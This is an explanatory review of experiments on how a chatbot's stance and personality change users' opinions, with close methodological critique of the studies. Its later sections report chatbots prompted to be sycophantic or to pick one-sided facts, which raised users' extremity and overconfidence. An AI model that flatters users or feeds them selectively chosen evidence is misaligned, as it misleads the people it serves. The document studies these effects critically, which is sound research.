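# How a chatbot's stance and delivery style change users' opinions

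## How experiments measure whether a chatbot changed someone's mind

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT about taxes, vaccines and elections, as well as recipes and computer code. In the last few years, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have begun to measure whether such conversations change what people think. They mostly use experiments in which a participant answers some opinion questions, talks with a chatbot that argues one side, and answers the questions again.

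These experiments build on older research on persuasion and use its vocabulary. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, define an attitude as someone's general evaluation of a person, object or issue, and persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. By that definition, a misleading argument that changes someone's attitude counts as persuasion, just as a sound one does. An opinion scale cannot show whether the influence was manipulation, which roughly means influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement.

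### What a reply carries

A chatbot's reply has a stance, some claims and a delivery style. The stance is the side it takes. If the motion is that space exploration is worth the money, an affirmative chatbot argues for it and a critical one argues against it. The claims are the facts and reasons given in support, such as the critical chatbot's claim that the same money would do more good in hospitals. Delivery style is how the chatbot presents its case, including its tone, expressed personality, emotion, confidence and pace. The critical chatbot can make the hospital point in one flat sentence, or add an exclamation mark and a friendly question, without changing its stance or claim.

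Other researchers make nearly the same distinctions. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) separates what an agent says from how it conveys it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content, structure and style.

It is hard to change one feature of a chatbot's replies while holding the others constant. Researchers steer a chatbot through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, and an instruction to sound more forceful may also lengthen the replies or change what they claim. When Marusich and colleagues prompted for extremely persuasive text, they also got exaggerated and manipulative language. An unwanted second difference between groups is called a confound. If a warm chatbot persuades more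 people than a cold one, it is worth checking whether the warm one also made more claims.

### The standard experiment

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) followed a typical sequence. Participants first rated their agreement with four statements about one topic. Two of the statements were worded in the opposite direction, so that someone who agreed with everything would not be counted as a supporter. Each participant then discussed the topic with a chatbot randomly assigned an affirmative or a critical stance. They could continue after three minutes, and the page advanced automatically after five. Participants then rated the chatbot, answered the four statements again, and only then learned what the study was about.

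Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, call this a pre-post design: people report the outcome both before and after the treatment, which here is the conversation. In its full form the design also has a control group, whose members answer the same questions at the same moments but talk with a chatbot about something else. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

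effect = (after − before, in the treated group) − (after − before, in the control group)

Researchers subtract the second bracket because a before-and-after comparison alone can mislead, in ways that Campbell and Stanley (1963) catalogued in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Outside events may change people's attitudes. In their example, a classroom study from 1940, France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda, and that event was more likely to have changed their attitudes than the reading was. People also grow tired or bored between the two measurements. Measurement can itself cause change, as when the first weigh-in of a diet study prompts people to eat less. A control group goes through all of this too, so the subtraction removes these effects. Outside events will rarely matter in a ten-minute online study, but they can matter a good deal when researchers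 return a month later to see whether an effect has lasted.

Researchers assign participants to chatbots at random because people who choose to argue with a chatbot that disagrees with them probably differ from people who avoid it, perhaps in how open they are to changing their minds. Random assignment does not stop people from leaving, though. If some participants quit because a critical chatbot annoys them, those who remain will look more persuadable than the group that started, so researchers have to compare dropout between groups.

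The control group should also chat with the bot, but about an unrelated subject, because chatting for several minutes might cheer people up, tire them or make them reflective whatever the subject. If the control group sat in silence, researchers couldn't separate those effects from the effect of the arguments. Not every study has a control group. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, every participant talked to a chatbot with an assigned side, so the results show how far apart the two sides left people but not how far either side moved them from where they would have been otherwise. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) added a control group of 18 students about two years after the main experiment because the journal's reviewers asked for one. Opinion on campus seemed stable over the interval, but students had not been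 randomly assigned to the control group or the main experiment.

Unlike the leaflets and recordings used in earlier persuasion research, a conversation of several turns lets the user object and the chatbot answer. Experimenters have less control over these conversations. No two participants read the same text, and Vonschallen and colleagues point out that researchers can guide a generative system's behaviour only indirectly, through the information they give it. Experimenters randomise the chatbot's instructions rather than its exact words, so they have to check that it followed them.

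It is safer to have each participant talk with only one chatbot than with both in turn, though using both may seem more efficient. The first conversation may change how a participant responds to the second, an effect called carryover, and persuasive conversations are especially likely to cause it. Liu and Zhang show that if average carryover differs between the two orders by an amount δ, pooling both rounds gives the true effect plus δ/2, however many people take part.

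### Answering as the researcher seems to want

Asking people the same question twice may itself affect their answers. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) lists priming, where the first round of questions draws attention to particular considerations; consistency, where people feel they ought to repeat their earlier answer; and demand effects, where they adjust their answers to what they think the study is about.

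Consistency pressure makes persuasion look smaller than it is, but demand effects usually make it look larger, because anyone who has just spent five minutes with a one-sided chatbot can guess which way the researcher expects their opinion to move. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic does little to correct for this, since its members have no expected direction to guess. Researchers rely on concealment instead. Eder and colleagues did not disclose the chatbot's assigned opinion until the end. Petty and colleagues told students that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality, and presented the opinion questions as a check on whether personal views had influenced the ratings.

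In survey experiments, asking for people's opinions before the treatment as well as after it has changed the measured effect little or not at all. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared this design with asking only afterwards across six experiments and found no significant difference in the estimates. Jordan and colleagues made the same comparison with 13,163 American adults and found that asking beforehand shrinks the measured effect slightly but consistently. They still recommend it in most cases, because knowing where each person started removes so much noise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,000 people if it asks only afterwards, and 200 to 600 if it also asks beforehand. These findings may not fully apply to chatbots, because the treatments were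 short pieces of text or changes in question wording, which reveal far less about a study's purpose than a long argument does.

### Points, percentage points and standard deviations

Studies report opinion change in different units. As an invented example, suppose people rate the statement "space exploration is worth its cost" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating rises from 3.00 to 3.30 among people who talk with an affirmative chatbot, and from 3.00 to 3.05 in the control group.

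- In scale points, the effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.
- In percentage points, it is 6.25. There are four steps between 1 and 5, so each step covers 25 points of a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.25 × 25 = 6.25.
- In standard deviations, it is 0.20, if the standard deviation of opinions (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) is 1.25 points, since 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20.

Standardized effects are only roughly comparable across studies. On a topic where people mostly agree with each other, the standard deviation might be 0.8, and the same quarter-point change becomes an effect of 0.31. Some studies divide by the standard deviation of the changes instead of the standard deviation of the opinions. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the changes in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.79, and the effect becomes 0.32 even though people moved no further. The response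 format also matters, because a slider from 0 to 100 can record a three-point shift, while a five-point item makes people either repeat their answer or move at least a quarter of the scale.

An average shift of 6.25 percentage points, or 0.25 points on a five-point scale, can result from different numbers of people changing their minds, so 6.25% is not necessarily the share who did. A quarter of the group could have moved up one step, or one person in sixteen could have moved from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If a quarter moved up one step, the share of supporters would rise by 25 percentage points if they all went from 3 to 4, but would not change if they all went from 4 to 5.

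### Regression to the mean

People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Part of any answer is accident: a passing mood, a misread word, a toss-up between "agree" and "strongly agree". Among people with unusually high scores, more of the accidents will have pushed upwards than downwards, and the same accidents will not all recur. Campbell and Stanley illustrate this with made-up test scores that average 10 and correlate at 0.5 between two sittings. Students who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second time, halfway back to the mean, although nobody has learned anything. When the spread of scores stays the same, the rule is:

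expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

Regression to the mean can distort comparisons between chatbots that agree with the user and chatbots that disagree. Suppose a study measures opinions twice on a scale from −2 to +2, with an average of 0 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two measurements. People who first answer +1 will average +0.9 the second time, even if they don't talk to a chatbot in between. If they do talk to one and it has no effect, they will still move 0.1 towards the opposing side. People who start at −1 will likewise move to −0.9. Averaged over everyone, chatbots that disagree with users will therefore appear to persuade them, while chatbots that agree will appear to push them away from the view they share.

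The distortion remains when the chatbots have a real effect. If both chatbots pull people 0.3 towards their own side, people who started at +1 will average 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 after talking to the critical chatbot and 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 after talking to the affirmative one. The apparent shifts are 0.4 and 0.2, so disagreement looks twice as persuasive as agreement even though the two are equally strong.

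Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the drift is the same in both groups and the researcher counts it as a gain in one and a loss in the other. Researchers can correct for the drift by comparing each person with control participants who started with the same opinion. Without a control group, the gap between the two end points (1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6) is still a valid measure of the two chatbots' combined effect, but researchers can't tell how much each chatbot contributed.

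### What older theories predict

Researchers take most of their expectations about chatbots from two ideas in social psychology. The first, the elaboration likelihood model, concerns how hard people think about a message. Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the information relevant to an issue, which is more likely when a person has both the motivation and the ability to do it. When both are high, persuasion follows a central route and depends on how well the arguments withstand scrutiny. When either is low, it follows a peripheral route and depends on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is attractive or an expert. This implies that a chatbot's delivery style should mainly sway users who are not weighing the arguments. The model also holds that changes made by the central route last longer and better resist counter-argument, which researchers cannot test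 with a questionnaire given straight after the chat.

Petty and colleagues tested whether having a personal stake in an issue changes what persuades people. They played 145 students a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination, which supposedly came from either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a high-school class. Some students believed the examination might be introduced the next year, and others believed it was ten years away. Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones did, and the difference was larger among those the examination would affect. The source had more influence on the students who would have left before it was introduced.

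Every version of the recording contained eight arguments because the number of arguments may itself work as a peripheral cue. Chaiken (1980) had found that involved listeners changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, but a listener can notice that one side has a lot to say without weighing any of it. The same problem arises with chatbots, which can produce dozens of factual claims. If people change their opinions after talking to one, the facts may have convinced them or the number of claims may have impressed them, and opinion scores alone can't distinguish the two.

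The two-route model is also hard to refute with a single result, because it allows the same feature to act as an argument, as a cue, or as a reason to think harder. A lively tone, for example, might win over an inattentive user directly or keep that user reading. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) rejected the division into two routes altogether. In their account, as Vonschallen and colleagues summarise it, arguments and cues are both evidence that people use in a single reasoning process.

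The similarity-attraction hypothesis is that people like those who resemble them. The psychologist Donn Byrne developed it in a 1961 article and a 1971 monograph, *The Attraction Paradigm*. In his experiments, participants filled in an attitude questionnaire and later saw a stranger's answers, which Byrne had made up to match theirs to varying degrees. The closer the match, the more they liked the stranger. The reason is still debated, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

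The hypothesis predicts that users will prefer a chatbot that shares their opinion, and perhaps one that shares their personality. Eder and colleagues also predicted that such a chatbot would be more persuasive. This second prediction further assumes that liking a source makes people adopt its views. In practice, an opinion-aligned chatbot has less room to change users' opinions because it argues for what they already believe, and a user who starts at the end of the scale cannot report stronger agreement.

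## An experiment that varied the chatbot's side and its personality together

Eder and colleagues tested whether people like a chatbot better, and change their minds more, when it resembles them in opinion or personality. They varied both kinds of resemblance in one experiment with 1,000 participants in the United Kingdom. Their paper, *Bytes of a Feather*, is part of the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

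Participants' opinions moved towards the side their chatbot argued by about 5 percent of the scale's length, and whether the chatbot was outgoing or reserved made almost no difference. People who disagreed with their chatbot moved further than people who agreed with it, but rated it as less persuasive, less competent and less trustworthy. It is hard to tell how much of the extra movement was persuasion, because every participant's chatbot argued a side.

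### The chatbots and the topics

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and their average age was 46. Each discussed one of five topics: mandatory quotas for women in leadership, the value of investing in space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, the use of animals in research, and limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Eder and colleagues chose topics that divide people moderately and don't depend on American politics.

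All participants talked to the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 under one of four system prompts, which combined an affirmative or critical stance with an extroverted or introverted personality. This two-by-two design is efficient because the comparison of stances and the comparison of personalities each use all 1,000 participants.

The first part of each prompt specified the chatbot's topic and side, with instructions to argue for that side directly and to bring the user back if they changed the subject. The second part described a personality, using keywords from the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire, along with habits of speech that linguists have found in extroverts and introverts. Introverts, for example, use fewer words for positive emotions and social life and talk more concretely. The last part specified short, conversational replies. The chatbot always began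 by asking what the participant thought, before it made any argument.

In one conversation from the paper, an extroverted chatbot agrees with a user who wants limits on hate speech. It starts its replies with "Exactly!", "Right!" or "Absolutely!" and ends them with a question. In another, an introverted chatbot opposes a user with the same view. In each reply it concedes a little and then objects, for instance that "hurtful" is subjective or that laws can't measure people's intentions. The introverted chatbot is calmer but hardly shy, and it argues in at least as much detail as the extroverted one.

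Eder and colleagues used two tests to check that the prompts worked. First, they had the model answer the questionnaire's twelve extroversion items ten times under each personality prompt. It averaged 5.00 out of 5 as an extrovert and 1.27 as an introvert, but the prompts contained keywords from the same questionnaire, which weakens this evidence. Second, they ran conversations between the chatbots and a simulated user, and asked GPT-5 to classify 50 transcripts. It identified the personality correctly in 47 and the side in all 50, so the chatbots did argue their assigned side, at least with a simulated user.

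### How far opinions moved

A person's opinion is the average of their answers to four statements, each scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with scores reversed for statements that oppose the motion. One of the tax statements is that we need more reliable data on how taxing the rich affects growth. Agreeing with it counts as support for higher taxes, although a sceptic could easily agree too. This adds noise and probably makes any effect on that topic look smaller.

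On average, opinions moved 0.198 points towards the extroverted chatbot's side and 0.200 points towards the introverted chatbot's side. The scale is four points long, so each shift equals about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of this size would result if four out of five participants each moved one of their four answers one step towards the chatbot's side and no other answers changed. Opinions after the conversation had a standard deviation of about 1.0, so the shift is about 0.2 standard deviations.

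Individual participants' shifts varied widely around this average. Eder and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each person's final opinion from their first opinion and the chatbot's side, and its predictions were typically off by about 0.6 points, three times the average shift. Some of that error must come from people who were unusually open or resistant to the chatbot, and some must come from people who answered a little differently the second time, but the data can't separate the two.

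Random assignment gives a firm estimate of the difference between the two sides. Among people with the same opinion beforehand, those who talked to an affirmative chatbot finished 0.401 points higher than those who talked to a critical one, with a standard error of 0.039 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.32 to 0.48. Chance is a very poor explanation for this gap, and so is anything that would have affected both groups equally, such as fatigue or a few minutes of thinking about the topic. But some participants may have adjusted their answers to what they thought the researchers expected, which would widen the gap just as persuasion would.

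The average shift of 0.2 points is half of this gap, and it would be the same whether the two chatbots were equally persuasive or only one had any effect. Suppose that support for the motions would have fallen by 0.2 points anyway, that the affirmative chatbot raised it by 0.4, and that the critical chatbot had no effect. The affirmative group would then finish 0.2 points up and the critical group 0.2 points down, which is roughly what happened. The experiment gives no sign of such a fall, but only a control group could have ruled it out.

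### Whether disagreement makes a chatbot more persuasive

Eder and colleagues predicted that opinion-aligned chatbots would persuade people more, but found that they persuaded people less. The table shows what their regressions imply for people who began one point above or below neutral. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the last column gives movement towards the chatbot's side.

| Opinion before | Chatbot | Rated persuasiveness | Rated trust | Opinion change |
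|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | affirmative (aligned) | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.00 |
| +1 | critical (misaligned) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| −1 | affirmative (misaligned) | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.38 |
| −1 | critical (aligned) | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.11 |

The misaligned chatbots appear to have moved these people by 0.35 points on average, and the aligned ones by about 0.05. Regression to the mean would produce a difference in the same direction even if both were equally persuasive, because people who start away from the average tend to move back towards it.

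The experiment's own figures show how much drift it would take. The average opinion was close to 0, so let *b* be the share of their distance from 0 that people would keep if they answered twice without a persuasive conversation in between. For someone who starts at +1 or −1, drift adds 1 − *b* to the apparent effect of a misaligned chatbot and takes the same amount away from an aligned one:

difference due to drift = 2 × (1 − *b*)

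The observed difference is 0.29 points. If *b* were 0.95, drift would produce 0.10 points of that, or about a third. It would produce about two thirds if *b* were 0.90 and all of it if *b* were 0.85, in which case disagreement would have given the chatbots no advantage.

This experiment did not measure *b*, but a control group from another experiment gives some guidance. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment with people whose belief in a conspiracy theory was at or above the midpoint of the scale, a group whose beliefs one would expect to drift. Those who chatted with an AI about something unrelated lowered their belief by only 1.40 points, on a scale where some participants moved by more than 25, and the change was close to zero whatever their initial level of belief. The control group's task can matter, though. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice experiment on feminism, control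 participants recorded their own views aloud instead of talking to a chatbot. Stating an opinion may make people more attached to it, which would hide some of the drift.

The conspiracy result makes it less likely that drift over ten minutes explains the whole advantage of disagreement. But that result comes from different questions and a different scale, and even a little drift would explain much of the advantage. The claim that GPT-5 persuades people better when it disagrees with them is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

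Random assignment can't establish the claim, because the gap between the two groups' final opinions always combines the effects of one aligned and one misaligned chatbot. The gap was somewhat larger among people who began at −1 (0.49 points) than among those who began at +1 (0.32). Drift doesn't affect this comparison, which suggests that the opinions of people who opposed a motion were easier to change overall than those of people who supported it. The evidence is thin, because the difference is barely statistically significant.

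Even if the advantage is real, it needn't mean that disagreement is a good way to persuade, because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move towards its position. Eder and colleagues played this down because only about 3 percent of participants had reached the end of the scale. But that count leaves out people who were close to the end. Someone who strongly agrees with three statements and agrees with the fourth can rise by at most a quarter of a point. An aligned chatbot may also repeat reasons that its user already knows, whereas a misaligned one is more likely to raise new ones.

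The four statements could also miss some of an aligned chatbot's effect. In the printed conversation about hate speech, the user starts by worrying that social media spreads hatred. The chatbot agrees and suggests penalties for platforms, then fines and the loss of licences, and the user ends by saying that closing sites down may be the only way. The statements cover whether limits on hate speech are a good idea, not how severe they should be, so a scale of general support would hardly register a shift towards harsher limits. One conversation doesn't show the average effect, and this user may have held that view all along.

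### Why the ratings and the opinion changes differ

The ratings followed the similarity-attraction hypothesis. For each additional point of prior support for the motion, participants rated the affirmative chatbot 0.23 points more competent and the critical chatbot 0.20 points less competent. The paper omits the minus sign from the second figure, although the interval beside it runs from −0.30 to −0.10. It also labels both figures *r*, the usual symbol for a correlation, but they match the slopes in its appendix, which are measured in points on the rating scale. Ratings of trust, warmth and satisfaction followed the same pattern. The more participants supported the motion, the more turns they took with an affirmative chatbot.

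The largest contrast was in persuasiveness. People one point from neutral rated an aligned chatbot about half a point more persuasive than a misaligned one, although the misaligned one seems to have moved them more. Eder and colleagues connect this with evidence that people struggle to tell whether an AI has influenced them. Their questions don't quite support that reading. Participants rated whether the chatbot was persuasive, was convincing, and argued compellingly. These ratings concern the quality of the argument, and nobody asked participants whether their own opinion had changed. Someone could reasonably think a chatbot argued very well for what they already believed, and correctly report that it hadn't changed their opinion.

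If regression to the mean explains all of the apparent advantage of disagreement, aligned and misaligned chatbots were equally persuasive, but users still rated the aligned ones half a point higher. Either way, the rating is a poor guide to which chatbot changes opinions more. A company that asked users which version was more convincing would pick the one that agreed with them.

The gap that Eder and colleagues found does not necessarily conflict with earlier evidence that people's attitudes correlate with how effective they think a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found a correlation of 0.41 after correcting for measurement error. Such a correlation can arise without any change in attitude, because people who already agree with a message will tend both to rate it highly and to report a favourable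 attitude afterwards. The participants who talked to aligned chatbots showed much the same pattern.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), each of 53 participants talked to a chatbot designed to influence their moral judgements and to a control chatbot. They rated the two about equally convincing and equally likeable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

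### What the personality result can exclude

The two personalities' average effects, 0.198 and 0.200 points, are so close that it is tempting to conclude that personality doesn't matter to persuasion. The sample supports a weaker conclusion. Eder and colleagues give no interval for the difference, but their other figures imply one. Each personality had about 500 participants, and individual opinion changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.63 points, so:

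standard error of the difference ≈ 0.63 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.04

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about −0.08 to +0.08 points. That excludes a difference of 0.1 or more, which is 2.5 percentage points on this scale. But the true effects could still be 0.24 for one personality and 0.16 for the other, which would make one 50 percent more persuasive than the other. The researchers had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which for opinion change is about 0.13 points, or nearly two thirds of the chatbots' average effect.

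It is harder to detect whether a chatbot persuades better when its personality matches the user's, because this requires comparing how the effect varies with users' extroversion under each prompt. By a similar calculation, the margin of error is about 0.1 points of opinion change per point of user extroversion. The opinion coefficients reported beside the personality results in the paper's regression table are all close to zero, but they don't rule out an effect on persuasion, because they measure changes in support for the motion rather than movement towards the chatbot's side. Affirmative chatbots raised support and critical ones lowered it, so a personality that made both more persuasive could leave average support unchanged.

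A null result also means little if participants didn't notice the personalities, and Eder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much participants noticed them. Their two checks relied on the model's own answers and on simulated conversations. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (2022), Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues used the same kind of linguistic evidence as Eder and colleagues to write scripts for an extroverted, an average and an introverted chatbot. The 34 participants used each one for four days. They recognised the extroverted and average chatbots as such, but didn't perceive the introverted one as introverted.

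Indirect evidence suggests that participants in the larger experiment noticed the chatbot's personality. They rated the extroverted chatbot 0.39 points warmer than the introverted one and took more turns with it on average (6.25 against 5.68). They were probably more satisfied with it as well. The paper's text reports the difference in satisfaction as non-significant (3.60 against 3.37, *p* = 0.064), but the regression table marks it as significant at the 0.001 level, which is consistent with the standard error given there. The personality prompts therefore changed how participants experienced the chatbot but had no detectable effect on how far it moved their opinions.

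But the personalities differed in more than extroversion. When Eder and colleagues gave the model the full questionnaire, the extroverted version also scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded, and as less prone to negative emotions. The introverted version had instructions to be more concrete, which might make an argument stronger, while the extroverted version had about 10 percent more turns to make its case. The paper doesn't report how many claims each version made. The two averages were nearly equal, which could mean that none of these differences mattered or that some of them cancelled out.

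Personality affected how some users rated the chatbot, though not as the researchers had predicted. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot much the same, but introverts rated the introverted one lower than extroverts did. For each additional point of a user's own extroversion, ratings of the introverted chatbot rose by about 0.18 points for competence, 0.19 for trust, 0.24 for satisfaction and 0.26 for warmth. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it tiring to keep up a conversation with a reserved partner, while extroverts were happy to fill the silence. The evidence for an effect of personality is much weaker than the evidence for an effect of opinion. In a combined analysis of competence ratings, the standardized association with shared opinion was 0.19. The paper gives 0.06 for shared personality, but the interval runs from −0.12 to just above zero, so the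 figure should be −0.06 and there may be no association at all.

In one experiment from *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 97 people chatted with both an extroverted and an introverted version of GPT-4 and rated how close they felt to each. The more extroverted people were, the closer they felt to the extroverted version, with a correlation of 0.28. Their extroversion had no relation to how close they felt to the introverted version, whereas Eder and colleagues found their only association with the introverted version. In a further experiment with 100 people, Castiello and colleagues copied each participant's scores on five personality traits into one chatbot and reversed them in another, and 64 percent felt closer to the copy.

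The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Castiello and colleagues told the chatbot to write as if chatting with a friend, and asked people whether they would get along with it if it were a real person. Eder and colleagues had people discuss a public issue with a chatbot that kept to the subject, and asked whether it was capable and reliable. People might like a reserved manner in a friend but find it awkward in a debate. Castiello and colleagues didn't measure opinions, so the fact that their participants felt close to a similar chatbot isn't evidence that it would have persuaded them.

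## Experiments comparing chatbots that oppose, support or balance a view

A chatbot that argues against a motion disagrees with users who support the motion but agrees with users who oppose it. Whether arguments against a motion persuade better than arguments for it is therefore a separate question from whether a chatbot persuades better when it disagrees with the user, though the two are easy to confuse.

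When most participants lean the same way, an experiment can confound the effect of a chatbot's stance on a motion with the effect of disagreeing with participants. If 80 percent of participants support a motion, and any chatbot moves people 0.4 points when it disagrees with them and 0.2 points when it agrees, the critical chatbot will move people 0.36 points on average (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the affirmative one only 0.24. Critical arguments will then look 50 percent more persuasive, even if neither side has the better case.

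Researchers can avoid this by giving each user a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with their view, or by recruiting undecided people.

### Chatbots that contradict or support each user

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students prepare for an online discussion about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student talked for five to ten rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. An opposing chatbot disagreed with everything the student said, a reinforcing one agreed with everything, and a balanced one gave an argument for each side. Students gave their views on the question before and after the conversation, and the researchers classified these as support, opposition or no clear stance.

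Sixteen of the 27 students who talked to the opposing chatbot changed category (59 percent), compared with nine of 27 for the reinforcing chatbot (33 percent) and nine of 29 for the balanced one (31 percent).

This measure favours the opposing chatbot, because a supporter who becomes a firmer supporter stays in the same category. Only four students in the whole experiment began without a clear stance, so at least five of the nine who changed after talking to the reinforcing chatbot must have left the side it was supporting. Probably about a third of people will answer this question differently after discussing it for a few minutes with anyone, and it seems unlikely that the chatbot's agreement caused these students to change sides.

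The opposing chatbot's advantage therefore amounts to about seven students. Its lead over the balanced chatbot is 28 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 53, and the difference would no longer be significant if one of the sixteen had kept their opinion. The paper's summary table also marks the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots as significant, but the text reports it as not significant, which matches the counts (*p* ≈ 0.06). Students gave their answers to the chatbot, so some may have conceded out of politeness. The experiment is some evidence that opposition unsettles more people's opinions than a balanced discussion does, but it is too small to show how many more, and its measure is too coarse to compare opposition with agreement.

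Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, rating it 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot and 5.49 for the balanced one. Two of the three trust questions were about whether the advice seemed impartial and objective. The reinforcing chatbot was just as one-sided as the opposing one, so students seem to have minded one-sidedness mainly when it went against their own views. Some of their distrust was better founded, because a chatbot instructed to contradict the user has to switch sides when the user starts to agree with it, and two students complained that it changed its opinions.

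Each student then discussed the same question by text with a research assistant, who was scripted to disagree for about ten minutes while gradually moving towards consensus. Students expressed agreement in 49 percent of exchanges after talking to the reinforcing chatbot, 39 percent after the balanced one and 31 percent after the opposing one. Open disagreement was rare in every group. Song and colleagues suggest that students picked up the reinforcing chatbot's agreeable manner. But they treated 502 exchanges from only 83 people as independent in their statistical test, which makes the result look more certain than it is. They also report that the assistant had no access to the chatbot conversations, yet students shared their screens with the same assistant during the session.

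Much larger experiments suggest a less pleasant after-effect when people turn to agreeable chatbots for personal support. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. They found that such chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships.

### How agreement makes opinions firmer

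*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with disagreement using a control group and a finer scale. The researchers deliberately produced sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, another with a chatbot that questioned those views, and a third with GPT-4o as it normally behaves. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

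The researchers measured how certain people were and how extreme their opinions were, meaning how far they were from the midpoint of the scale. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and the disagreeing one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on extremity.

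Agreement and disagreement therefore moved people about equally far in opposite directions. Without the control group, regression to the mean would have made the disagreeing chatbot look stronger. The agreeing chatbot was at least as effective even though it had less room to move people. However, the disagreeing chatbot had a gentler task than the critical chatbots in the experiment by Eder and colleagues. It was told to open people up to other perspectives, whereas theirs argued one side throughout.

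By contrast, the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that in election experiments by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot that backed a national candidate persuaded only people who had initially opposed that candidate. Committed supporters may have had little room to become more favourable. How much a chatbot gains from disagreeing with users may therefore depend on the scale and on how firmly like-minded users already hold its view.

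Rathje and colleagues used their third experiment to separate the effect of a chatbot praising the user's view from the effect of it supplying facts in favour of that view. The one-sided facts mainly accounted for the change in how extreme and certain users' views were, while the praise made the conversation more enjoyable.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that one-sided facts can mislead even someone who reasons correctly. It compares examples drawn from the world as it is with examples drawn from the world as the user believes it to be. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone thinks a traffic scheme works in either 80 percent or 50 percent of towns, and considers the two equally likely. The true figure is 50 percent. Each success they hear about multiplies the odds in favour of 80 percent by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies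 them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

- A fair sample of ten towns might contain five successes and five failures. The odds become 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.11, which is a probability of about 10 percent.
- A chatbot that picks towns to suit the higher figure offers eight successes and two failures. The odds become 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9, which is a probability of about 87 percent.

Every town is real in both cases. The user's only mistake is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample.

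In an experiment reported with that analysis, people who used a default GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. This is only a before-and-after change, and confidence may rise in any discussion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans each discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions.

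Participants' confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6 percent of those with the ordinary chatbot, but the overall comparison of all four versions narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. Participants also trusted the objective chatbot less (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5).

Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, whichever version they talked to, but the direction of the changes differed. After talks with the ordinary chatbot, about three quarters of the changes were away from neutral, compared with about half after talks with the objective one. Naveed and Fain report these shares only descriptively, but the difference shows why counting how many people changed their minds, as Song and colleagues did, can mislead.

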